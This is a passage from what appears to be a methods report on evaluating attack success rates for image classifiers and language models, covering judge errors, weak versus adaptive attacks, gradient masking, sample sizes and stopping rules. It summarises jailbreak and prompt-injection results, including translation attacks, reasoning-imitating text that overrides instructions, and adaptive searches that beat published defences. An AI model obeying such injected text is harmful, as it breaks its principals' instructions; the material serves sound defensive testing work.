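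The largest discrepancy comes from different definitions of success. The attack that Nguyen and colleagues scored at 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. The first judge only checked that an answer contained no listed refusal phrase, while the second, a language model, assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. On 50 requests to each of three small models, the attack ranked first of eight methods under the first judge and last under the second.

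The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contained neither a refusal nor any help, so 96.0% is far too high as a measure of harmful assistance. The 2.7% is less certain, because nobody had checked the second judge against human labels in this setting. In a separate experiment with repeated requests, the second judge reported success on 50% of goals, compared with about 42% in an informal manual review and 100% for the refusal phrases. This supports the second judge only for that type of answer.

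A bigger sample wouldn't have helped with any of this. Beyer and colleagues compared the judges from HarmBench and StrongREJECT on 5,269,564 answers, from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT defines success more strictly and, as expected, consistently gave lower rates, but the size of the gap varied with the attack and the model. They report biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models. A sample this large gives a very precise measure of the disagreement, but it doesn't show which judge is right. For new attacks and defences, they recommend checking about 100 answers by hand. That would easily expose an error like the one with the translations, but it is too few to establish an FPR below 1%.

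### The same attack in different set-ups

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate can mislead if the test's requests are unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests, which included a question about the subscription model of adult websites. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported attack success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of those "successes" may have been cases where the models rightly answered permitted questions.

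Software settings can also change the attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen, varying the template that formats the conversation, the rules for which characters the attack may use, and the numerical precision of the model. On the same 100 requests, the rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It was 47% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

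The range from 71% to 85% is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone would typically produce a spread of about ten points between the highest and lowest of five equally effective versions if each had a separate set of 100 requests. Using the same requests should reduce that scatter, but the attack's own randomness adds some back. The drop to 47% is far too large to be chance. Another experiment, on Llama 2, also found a drop too large to be chance. The success rate fell from 91% to 63% when the test mishandled a single blank character that the model normally produces at the start of its answer. A tester who made this mistake would see no error message and would conclude that the model was much more robust than it is.

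Some settings belong to the attack itself, such as how many rounds of revision it makes or which style of persuasion it uses. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report results across these settings instead of only the best one. They propose publishing the best rate, the mean rate and the "union coverage", which is the share of goals on which at least one setting succeeds. They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests:

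| Attack and model | Settings | Mean | Best | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Encoded text, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoded text, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

With a 5% threshold, Llama-3.1-8B would pass on the mean and fail on the other two measures. The mean is a poor basis for a security verdict because an attacker has no reason to use settings that don't work. The mean also depends on which settings the tester includes. In the encoded-text test on Mistral-7B, 30 of the 36 settings had success rates of 28% or less, and the other six ranged from 49% to 81%. Leaving out those 30 would raise the mean for the same model from 15.9% to about 66%.

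Union coverage is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is the most sensitive to a judge's false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, 50 failed attempts per goal will produce at least one false success on about 39.5% of goals. For 36 settings, the figure is 30%. Maple and colleagues used HarmBench's judge, so the 43% for Llama-3.1-8B could include a good many false successes. People should therefore confirm at least one success for each goal counted before a verdict is based on union coverage.

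## What if the attack used in the test was too weak?

A bad judge can make the measured attack success rate too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make it too low. With a correct judge, the test therefore shows that the system is at least this vulnerable, but not how much worse it might be.

In the running example, three successes on 100 goals gave a confidence interval of 1.0% to 8.5%, but that interval describes only the attack used in the test. The best attack that the threat model permits does at least as well, so the lower limit applies to it too, while the upper limit does not. The tester therefore knows only that the best attack's success rate is probably 1.0% or more. Testing more goals would make that lower limit more precise but would not provide an upper limit for the best attack.

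If none of 10,000 independent attempts with one attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 0.03%, but a different attack could still work nearly every time. An early version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test and train its models, found that text imitating a model's own reasoning could override the instructions given to GPT-5.1. This kind of attack was new and succeeded more than 95% of the time. No number of failed attempts with older kinds of attack would have revealed the problem.

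### Combining several attacks

Testers usually try several attacks. For a security verdict, they should count an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it:

robust accuracy = inputs classified correctly under every attack / all inputs.

This is the worst case per example. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used it for AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Three use gradients, which measure how small changes to each pixel would affect the classifier's scores. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random. The results below are for one CIFAR-10 classifier, which got 92.80% of unaltered images right.

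| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| First gradient attack | 59.09% |
| Second gradient attack | 33.61% |
| Third gradient attack | 31.19% |
| Square Attack | 64.22% |
| Worst case per example | 29.35% |

If the pass mark is a robust accuracy of 30%, the classifier passes against the strongest single attack. It fails on the worst case per example, where an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it, because other attacks broke some images that the strongest one missed. Averaging robust accuracy over the four attacks gives 47.0%, which is misleading for the same reason as an average over one attack's settings.

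Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the exception, where AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher, the developers had used an attack that required much more computation.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a weak attack can reverse a large difference between two models. In its developers' own tests, the classifier in the table had a robust accuracy of 58.6%, well above the 47.04% reported for a standard adversarially trained model. Under AutoAttack, the standard model scored 44.04%, almost 15 points higher than the classifier.

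Much smaller differences can be informative among classifiers that have held up against strong attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Adding another attack lowered the robust accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 entries on an early version by only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. Sampling error, about 0.9 points for 10,000 images, was therefore a bigger concern than AutoAttack's known weaknesses. However, the extra attack was also gradient-based, and Carlini and colleagues warn that nearly identical attacks add little.

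### When a gap of 0.2 points is a warning

A typical gradient attack calculates how to change each pixel to make the classifier less sure of the right answer, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Some defences stop this from working by hiding the gradient that the attack follows, without making the classifier more robust. The altered images that would fool the classifier still exist. This is called gradient masking, and developers often cause it by accident.

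Very large scores are one cause. A classifier gives each category i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities p_i. If y is the correct category, a common attack tries to increase −log p_y. The gradient of this quantity is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where ∇z_i describes how the score z_i changes with each pixel, and the sum is over the wrong categories. When the classifier is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0. The whole expression is then close to zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can have this effect without changing a single decision, because the highest score is still the highest.

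Croce and Hein found a classifier whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack whose formula is affected by the size of the classifier's scores. Another gradient attack, whose formula isn't affected by their size, reduced robust accuracy to 41.16%.

Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it has less information than a gradient attack and should do worse. Carlini and colleagues expect this to hold for individual images as well as on average, so there should be very few images on which gradient attacks fail and a gradient-free search succeeds. If there are many, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

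AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, on the images that survived the gradient attacks. If this lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, AutoAttack issues a warning, and RobustBench flags the classifier. In a test of 10,000 images, 0.2 points is only 20 images, which would rarely affect a verdict directly. But each of those images had an adversarial example that the gradient attacks failed to find, and they may have missed many more.

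The first classifier that RobustBench flagged had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

A gap like this doesn't always mean that the classifier is weak. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Square Attack did better than any single gradient attack on eight of the nine classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, by between 0.6 and 5.6 points. One of the eight had a gap of 0.9 points, but a proof guaranteed that its robust accuracy on the test images was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack had already lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%, so even a perfect attack could have lowered it by only another 0.64 points. A flag is therefore a reason to attack the classifier harder before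 giving a verdict.

Carlini and colleagues recommend other checks that take little effort. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't raise the success rate, and if it does, the attack stopped too early. An attack allowed to change the image without limit should succeed every time, so a rate below 100% means something is wrong with the attack.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

A tester can also check an attack by running it on a system that is certain to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each image, they generate altered copies, some well inside the permitted limit ε and others exactly at it. They then replace only the classifier's last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every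 copy at the limit is a successful attack on the original image.

The tester then runs the original attack on the modified classifier. Since every image now has a known weakness, a sound attack should succeed almost every time, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try about the same number of random changes. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted weakness is too easy to find and the test proves little.

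The researchers applied the test to 13 published defences whose developers had overestimated their robustness, and it flagged 11 of the original evaluations. In one, the attack found a planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers traced this to a coding error that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, it found every planted weakness, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

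The test missed two flawed evaluations, so an attack that passes may still be too weak. One team had used a sound attack incorrectly, aiming it away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one. On images that the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this error because the modified classifier gets every unaltered image right. For the other defence, random changes found more than 75% of the planted weaknesses, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

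An attack that fails the test can still break a defence. Four of the improved attacks that broke these 13 defences scored below 95%. Their successes were real, but a stronger attack might have found more.

A low score shows that the measured rate is unreliable but not how far off it is, because real weaknesses can be much harder to find than planted ones. The score therefore can't be used to correct the measured rate the way a judge's true positive rate can. For a defence that tries to detect altered images, the original attack succeeded about 1% of the time and found 26% of the planted weaknesses. Dividing 1% by 0.26 suggests a true rate of about 4%, but an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded more than 88% of the time.

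### Attacks designed for the defence

That last attack was adaptive, meaning it was tailored to the defence. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use, because existing attacks may fail against a new defence for trivial reasons, as with the cipher that shifts letters by 14 places. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is a standard rule in security. Only something easy to replace, such as a key, may stay secret.

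Many developers of defences for language models haven't followed this advice. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. Some of their automated attacks used a language model to propose new text, scored the results, and used the scores to improve the next proposals. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

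Three of them had been tested on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI also used:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign (trains the model on attacks) | 2% | 96% |

With a 5% threshold, all three defences pass against fixed attacks and fail against adaptive ones. The one-point difference in the middle column is useless for choosing between them. Running more test cases would have made the estimate of that difference more precise, but no more useful for the choice.

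A developer might object that these attackers had unrealistic advantages. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and when they attacked filters that screen for malicious text, they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They justify this by saying they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. The objection has some force if an operator's attackers are mostly amateurs, and the researchers say that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attacks.

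But keeping a defence secret may not help much. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy lowered the success rate by 19 points, a large difference, but 76% is still far above any threshold an operator is likely to choose.

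Even these searches missed attacks that people found. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A tester who used only the search would have concluded that the defence held in nearly a third of those cases.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

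Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the other models for resisting them while still completing their tasks. GPT-Red can try an attack, read the response and revise the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for human testers. With a 15% threshold, GPT-5.1 would have passed on the human results and failed on GPT-Red's.

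OpenAI notes that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider, so this doesn't show that machines are now better at finding every kind of weakness. Practising on the target also helped. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try attacks first. The results also don't contradict those of Nasr and colleagues, who used a different automated attacker and counted a case as broken if anyone in a large group succeeded.

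OpenAI also used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6, which is much more robust than its predecessors. Its measured robustness depends on the attack. The success rates below come from OpenAI's paper and announcement, and some are converted from the share of attacks the model resisted.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, reused | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
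| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Text that imitates the model's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Attacks and scenarios kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The model fails the last two tests with a 1% threshold, but only the last with a 5% threshold. The 0% is the least informative result, because human attacks from the same competition had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, even though GPT-Red could break that model in most of them. If an attack does poorly against a system known to be weak, its failure against another system isn't good evidence that the other system is secure.

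The last row may exaggerate the risk. It includes attacks OpenAI chose because they had worked especially well against another model, and some test cases had ambiguous or incorrect labels. The new GPT-Red attacks in the third row were also tested against GPT-5.6 without the other safeguards that protect OpenAI's products.

Other features of the tests could make the model look too secure. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the same attack for training and testing, even if it is the strongest one available, because a system can learn to resist that attack in particular. OpenAI reduced this problem by keeping some attacks and whole types of task out of training, but most of the attacks in those tests still came from GPT-Red. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, longer conversations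 and jailbreaks. The results for GPT-5.6 are good evidence of progress against prompt injection, but an independent attacker with different methods would better test whether the remaining rate is below 5%.

### Could a test ever show that a system is secure?

Nasr and colleagues accept that tests based on attacks can only show that a system is insecure, because a better attack could overturn any pass. The most that testers can do with such a test, they say, is try hard to break a defence and fail.

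A tester can still make a bounded claim, such as "an attacker with this knowledge, this access and this much computing time succeeded on fewer than 4% of goals". A better attack found later wouldn't make this claim false, but its value as a guide to future attacks depends on how well similar claims have held up. The standard adversarially trained classifier lost only three points when Croce and Hein re-tested it, so a tester might reasonably allow a few points for better attacks on classifiers of that kind. The results on AgentDojo suggest that a safe allowance would be at least about 95 points for a new defence against prompt injection that has faced only fixed attacks.

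A claim that the system resists attacks up to a certain strength may be enough if breaking it would cost the attacker more than they would gain. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as truly secure. That standard is right for a bank, but perhaps too strict for a chatbot that recommends films. The operator should also consider whether other people could reuse the attack without paying to find it themselves.

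For some image classifiers, a mathematical certificate can rule out every attack within the threat model. One way to produce a certificate is to calculate limits on the scores that the classifier could give to any permitted version of an image. If these limits guarantee that the correct category always scores highest, no attack can succeed on that image. The limits are often looser than necessary, so some robust images don't get a certificate. The share of images with a certificate is therefore a minimum for robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under attack is a maximum.

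The MNIST classifier with a certified minimum of 93.32% and a measured maximum of 93.96% passes on the tested images if the pass mark is 93%, and no future attack can change that. If the pass mark is 94%, it fails. At 93.5%, the verdict is undecided until someone finds a better attack or proof.

Carlini and colleagues point out that such a proof covers only the images for which someone has calculated it. This matters less if those images are a random sample. With 10,000 test images, the 95% interval for the certified share is 92.8% to 93.8%, so robust accuracy on other images from the same source is probably at least 92.8%, whatever the attack.

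A certificate applies only to the stated kind of change, so a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover a rotated digit. Developers also usually have to design the classifier with the proof in mind. MNIST is an easy case, too. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues still judged certified defences less robust than adversarial training.

Language models present a more basic obstacle because prompts have no natural ε, so there is no obvious set of permitted changes for a proof to cover. An operator can sometimes get a guarantee from the software around the model instead. If an agent has no means of sending money, no planted instruction can make it send any, however high the attack success rate. This guarantee covers only that one harm, and it isn't available when the agent needs to make payments.

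## How much precision is worth paying for?

A more precise attack success rate improves a verdict only if it could change the verdict. Suppose the threshold is 5%. If attacks succeed on 60 of 100 goals, the system fails, and testing another 10,000 goals would only give a more exact failure rate. If attacks succeed on three of 100, the verdict is undecided, and testing another 900 goals might settle it.

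This rule works for sampling error, but other errors could still move a rate across the threshold, and testing more goals won't fix them. If no attack succeeds on 1,000 goals, a better attack could still reverse the verdict, so the tester should improve the attack. If 60% succeed, a better attack wouldn't change the verdict, but a more accurate judge might, so the tester should check the judge.

People also use attack success rates for purposes other than a verdict. A developer training a model to resist attacks may want to know whether the latest version has cut the rate from 60% to 57%, even though both versions fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the developer needs about 3,300 goals per version, or fewer if both versions face the same goals. A precise rate is also useful to operators with different thresholds. If 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the interval of 2.1% to 4.3%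 is precise enough for a verdict at a 5% threshold but not at a 4% threshold.

Comparing two defences usually takes more prompts than showing that one of them is good enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates both numbers for a harm rate of 1%. A run of 299 prompts without a harmful answer is enough to show that a model's true rate is probably below 1%. Distinguishing a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 prompts per model, with a 20% chance of missing the difference.

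### The cost of a narrow gap

Suppose an operator would accept a true rate of 1% but not one of 3%, and wants no more than a 5% chance of a wrong verdict in either case. If p₀ is the acceptable rate and p₁ the unacceptable one, the number of independent trials needed is about

n = (1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail of the normal curve. For 1% and 3%, this gives about 490 trials. For 1% and 1.5%, it gives about 5,300.

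The number of trials needed to tell two attack success rates apart rises with the inverse square of the gap between them. The gap between 1% and 1.5% is a quarter of the gap between 1% and 3%, which on its own would multiply the number of trials by 16. The actual increase is about elevenfold, because measured rates scatter less around 1.5% than around 3%.

Each trial can also take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes per prompt for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose text to add to a request. (A forward pass is one run of the model, which normally produces one word or part of a word.) PAIR, which uses one language model to write attacks on another, needs up to 60 responses each from the attacker, the target and the judge. That is about 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge's. With GCG, distinguishing a 1% success rate from 3% would take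 about 125 million forward passes, and distinguishing 1% from 1.5% would take about 1.4 billion.

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) timed a combination of six attacks, including GCG and PAIR, that made 727 attempts at each request. The combination took an average of 1,731 seconds (about 29 minutes) per request on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. In the table below, a trial is one request attacked with all six methods.

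| Rates to separate | Trials | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 170 | 3 days |
| 1% and 3% | 490 | 10 days |
| 1% and 2% | 1,550 | 31 days |
| 1% and 1.5% | 5,300 | 106 days |
| 1% and 1.1% | 112,000 | 6 years |

A tester can divide this work among many processors, but finding enough harmful prompts is harder. The common sets contain only a few hundred, so for the last three rows the tester would have to write thousands more that aren't near-copies of each other.

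Whether a test is worth its price depends on what mistakes would cost. Suppose the operator thinks that true attack success rates of 1% and 3% are equally likely, and that a false pass would cost $1 million and a false fail $100,000. Without a test, deploying the system has an expected cost of $500,000 and withholding it $50,000, so the operator should withhold it. A perfect test would save that $50,000, so no test can be worth more than that.

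A test with 490 trials that passes the system if eight or fewer attacks succeed has about a 4% chance of a false pass if the true rate is 3%, and a 6% chance of a false fail if it is 1%. The test reduces the expected cost by $26,000, to about $24,000, which saves about $53 per trial. If the operator were already 99% sure that the true rate was 1%, the best choice without a test would be to deploy, and the same test would save only about $3,600, or $7 per trial.

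If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the six attacks cost about $1.44 per request, so the computing would be worth buying in either case. But the models in that study were small (under 10 billion parameters), and the price doesn't include people's time. Adapting a strong attack to a particular model often takes a lot of manual work.

### Starting with a small test

A tester can often skip most of the goals by running a small test first. With a 5% threshold, ten successes on 100 goals are enough for a fail. A system with a true rate of 20% has a 99.8% chance of reaching ten, so a tester who planned to use 1,000 goals would almost always be able to skip the other 900. If the small test can fail a system but not pass it, it can't add false passes. It does add a few false fails, since a system with a true rate of exactly 5% has about a 3% chance of reaching ten successes.

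Beyer and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for research, in which each new set of harmful prompts comes with a small fixed subset for trying out ideas and researchers use the full set for their main claims. They warn that researchers will have less reason to run the full test if reviewers start accepting results from the subset.

Keeping the stages separate also avoids overstating how well the chosen defence works. Suppose ten defences all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each on 100 different goals. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be 5% or 6% by chance. If the researcher picks that defence and reports its score from the small test, it will look almost twice as good as it is. Retesting only that defence on fresh goals avoids this.

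Another way to save money is to predict the result of an expensive attack from a cheap one. *Fast Proxies* ran the six attacks on 300 requests for each of 33 open-weight models, then tried asking for the harmful content directly, once per request, which took about one second each time. On one processor, the full set of attacks would take about six days per model, and the direct requests would take five minutes.

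Direct requests predicted how the models would rank under the six attacks well, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across model families. Kendall's τ was 0.83, which means that the two tests put about nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order. Direct requests were much less useful for predicting the six attacks' success rate. They generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the six attacks broke almost every time. A tester who applied a 5% threshold to the direct-request rate would have passed most of the models, regardless of how often the six attacks succeeded against them.

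These predictors are therefore good for choosing which versions of a model to test properly, but not for the verdict. The nine-out-of-ten figure is an average over pairs that include very robust and very weak models, and the pairs in the wrong order are likely to be those with similar robustness. If a tester uses fewer than 50 direct requests, often none succeed against the more robust models, so the test can't rank those models.

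*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes screening image classifiers before running the more compute-intensive attacks. The screening includes a score based on how well a classifier's internal representations separate the categories. Computing the score requires no attack and was about 30 times faster than a standard gradient attack in an earlier study, which tested only convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. Talluri reports a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's ranking, about the same agreement as for direct requests.

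The screening stage also checks for gradient masking, and 92% of the classifiers it flagged did have the problem. For a screen, the number of masked classifiers it failed to flag matters more. An unnecessary flag only leads to an extra test, but a masked classifier that isn't flagged can wrongly pass if the tester relies on the screen to decide which classifiers need stronger attacks.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

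A tester can also check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for this in the 1940s. To distinguish a true rate of 3% from one of 1%, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at 3% by their probability at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 3 (3%/1%), and each failed attack multiplies it by about 0.98 (97%/99%). With a 5% risk of error each way, the system fails if the ratio reaches 19 (95%/5%) and passes if it falls to 1/19.

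One success cancels the effect of about 54 failed attacks. The table shows when the tester can stop.

| Successes so far | Pass at trial | Fail if reached by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | Not possible |
| 1 | 200 | Not possible |
| 2 | 254 | Not possible |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |

A system with no successes in 145 trials passes. A test of fixed length would need only 99 trials without a success to put the 95% upper bound below 3%. The other 46 are needed because this test checks the result after every trial. About 23% of systems with a true rate of 1% pass at this first opportunity.

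According to Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 290 trials on average if the true rate is 1% and about 200 if it is 3%, compared with 490 for a test of fixed size. The figure of 200 is slightly too low because the approximation ignores how far the last success takes the likelihood ratio past 19, which is usually well past. If the true rate is about 1.8%, the average is more than 400, and a single test can run far beyond 490. A tester with a limited budget should decide in advance what to do if the money runs out before the test ends.

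Among tests with the same error rates, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest trials on average when the true rate is one of the two it is set up to distinguish. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to check whether an update has reduced an agent's success rate on its tasks from 90% to 80%. The paper estimates that this takes an average of 52 trials if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%, compared with 109 for a test with a fixed number of trials.

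Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for repeated looks at the results. A tester who looks five times at equally spaced points, using the usual 5% significance level each time, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter level at every look, about 1.6% for five looks, to keep the total risk at 5%. This method suits tests that run in batches, but the tester must fix the number of looks in advance.

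Arviv and colleagues tested early stopping on the scores of 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark. That is a large saving if a rough score is enough, but a 2.5-point margin around a rate of 3% would still include a 5% threshold. Another of their rules, stopping when the score is clearly above or below the threshold, is more useful for a verdict. With this rule, testers spend little on systems far from the threshold and have more money left for those near it.

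Other methods let the tester check as often as they like and stop at any time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one for deciding whether a model breaks a rule too often. After n trials, the margin around the measured rate is

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted risk of error. The model passes when the measured rate plus the margin is no higher than the threshold.

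This margin holds for every n at once, but it is very wide for low rates. With a δ of 5% and no successes, a system would need about 1,220 trials to pass a 5% threshold and about 32,000 to pass a 1% threshold. A test with a fixed number of trials needs only 59 and 299. The formula gives the same margin for a rate near zero as for one near 50%, where results scatter most, so most of the trials are unnecessary at the low rates that matter in security. Wald's test is a better choice for a tester who can name an acceptable and an unacceptable rate.

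Stopping rules can also be based on the chance of encountering a kind of failure that hasn't appeared yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on that chance after each session, and the developer stops testing when the bound is low enough. The idea comes from estimating how many animals belong to species that nobody has seen yet. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. A proposed extension reduces the number of human labels by using a cheap judge for some results.

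The basic method assumes that test sessions are a random sample of how people will use the system. An extension allows a different sample if the tester knows how it differs from real use. These assumptions are reasonable for accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a database. But attackers look for rare failures on purpose, and nobody knows in advance how often they will try each one. A developer could use the method to decide when to stop looking for accidents, but would still need a separate test with deliberate attacks.

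### Guard bands and the cost of each mistake

Engineers who check manufactured parts have a similar problem when a measurement is close to a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reproduces an international guide to this problem, JCGM 106:2012. If an inspector accepts every part that measures within the limit, a part that measures almost exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being outside it. To reduce false passes, the inspector can accept only parts that measure inside the limit by some margin, called a guard band.

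The guide gives an example with ball bearings, which are allowed to wobble by up to 2 micrometres. About 4.2% of those produced exceed this. The manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of production to be bad bearings that pass inspection, and achieves this by accepting only bearings whose measured wobble is 1.7 micrometres or less. This also rejects good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of production, so most of the rejected bearings are good.

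A guard band of two standard errors, a common choice in metrology, gives almost the same result for attack success rates as requiring the whole confidence interval to be below the threshold. With 1,000 goals and a 5% threshold, the standard error is about 0.69 points, so the highest measured rate that passes is about 3.6%.

A guard band can also reduce the risk of wrongly finding a failure. If police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, and their radar has a standard error of 2%, they should issue a ticket only from about 107 km/h. A regulator could likewise require a product to fail by a clear margin before banning it.

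The width should depend on the costs of a false pass and a false fail. Let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail, and P the probability, given the test result, that the true rate is above the threshold. Passing the system has the lower expected cost if

P ≤ 1 / (1 + L).

Kaur uses the same rule to work out how much evidence a test must provide. The table gives the highest measured rate that should pass a 5% threshold, assuming the tester had no strong expectation about the rate before the test.

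| Cost of a false pass relative to a false fail | Highest passing rate, 1,000 goals | Highest passing rate, 10,000 goals |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Equal | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 times | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| 100 times | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The usual guard band of two standard errors corresponds to treating a false pass as about 43 times as bad as a false fail. An agent that controls a power station would need a wider band, while a narrower one would suit a chatbot that recommends films.

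In the earlier test with 490 trials, a false pass was ten times as expensive as a false fail. Passing the system on six or fewer successful attacks, instead of eight or fewer, lowers the expected cost from about $24,000 to about $15,000 without any extra trials.

The table also shows who benefits from extra precision. Suppose a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail, and a developer's system has a true rate of 4%. The system has about a 16% chance of passing with 1,000 goals and about a 99% chance with 10,000, because the larger test has a narrower guard band. That developer has good reason to pay for the larger test. A developer whose system has a true rate of 1% would almost certainly pass with 1,000 goals and gains almost nothing from the other 9,000.

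According to *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, laboratories must take uncertainty into account, directly or indirectly, when deciding whether something meets a requirement. AI testers would do well to follow the same rule. But a guard band covers only errors that someone has estimated. OIML's guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected all significant known systematic errors, and a weak attack's success rate doesn't meet that condition.

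If a false pass would be harmful enough, it is sensible to treat an undecided result as a fail. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with a threshold for capability instead of attack success. A model above that threshold could significantly help people trying to make weapons such as biological or chemical ones, and the company's policy required stricter protections for it, called ASL-3. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, so it released the model with the ASL-3 protections. Such a policy will sometimes restrict a harmless model, so it is justified only if those restrictions do much less harm than false passes would.

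### Dividing a budget

Suppose a tester has tried a fixed set of attacks on 1,000 goals, and the judge has counted 30 successes. The measured rate is 3.0%, the threshold is 5%, and the tester has $20,000 left. Testing another goal with the same attacks costs $2, a human label costs $10, and an adaptive attack on one goal costs $100. These prices are invented, but adaptive attacks usually cost much more than fixed ones.

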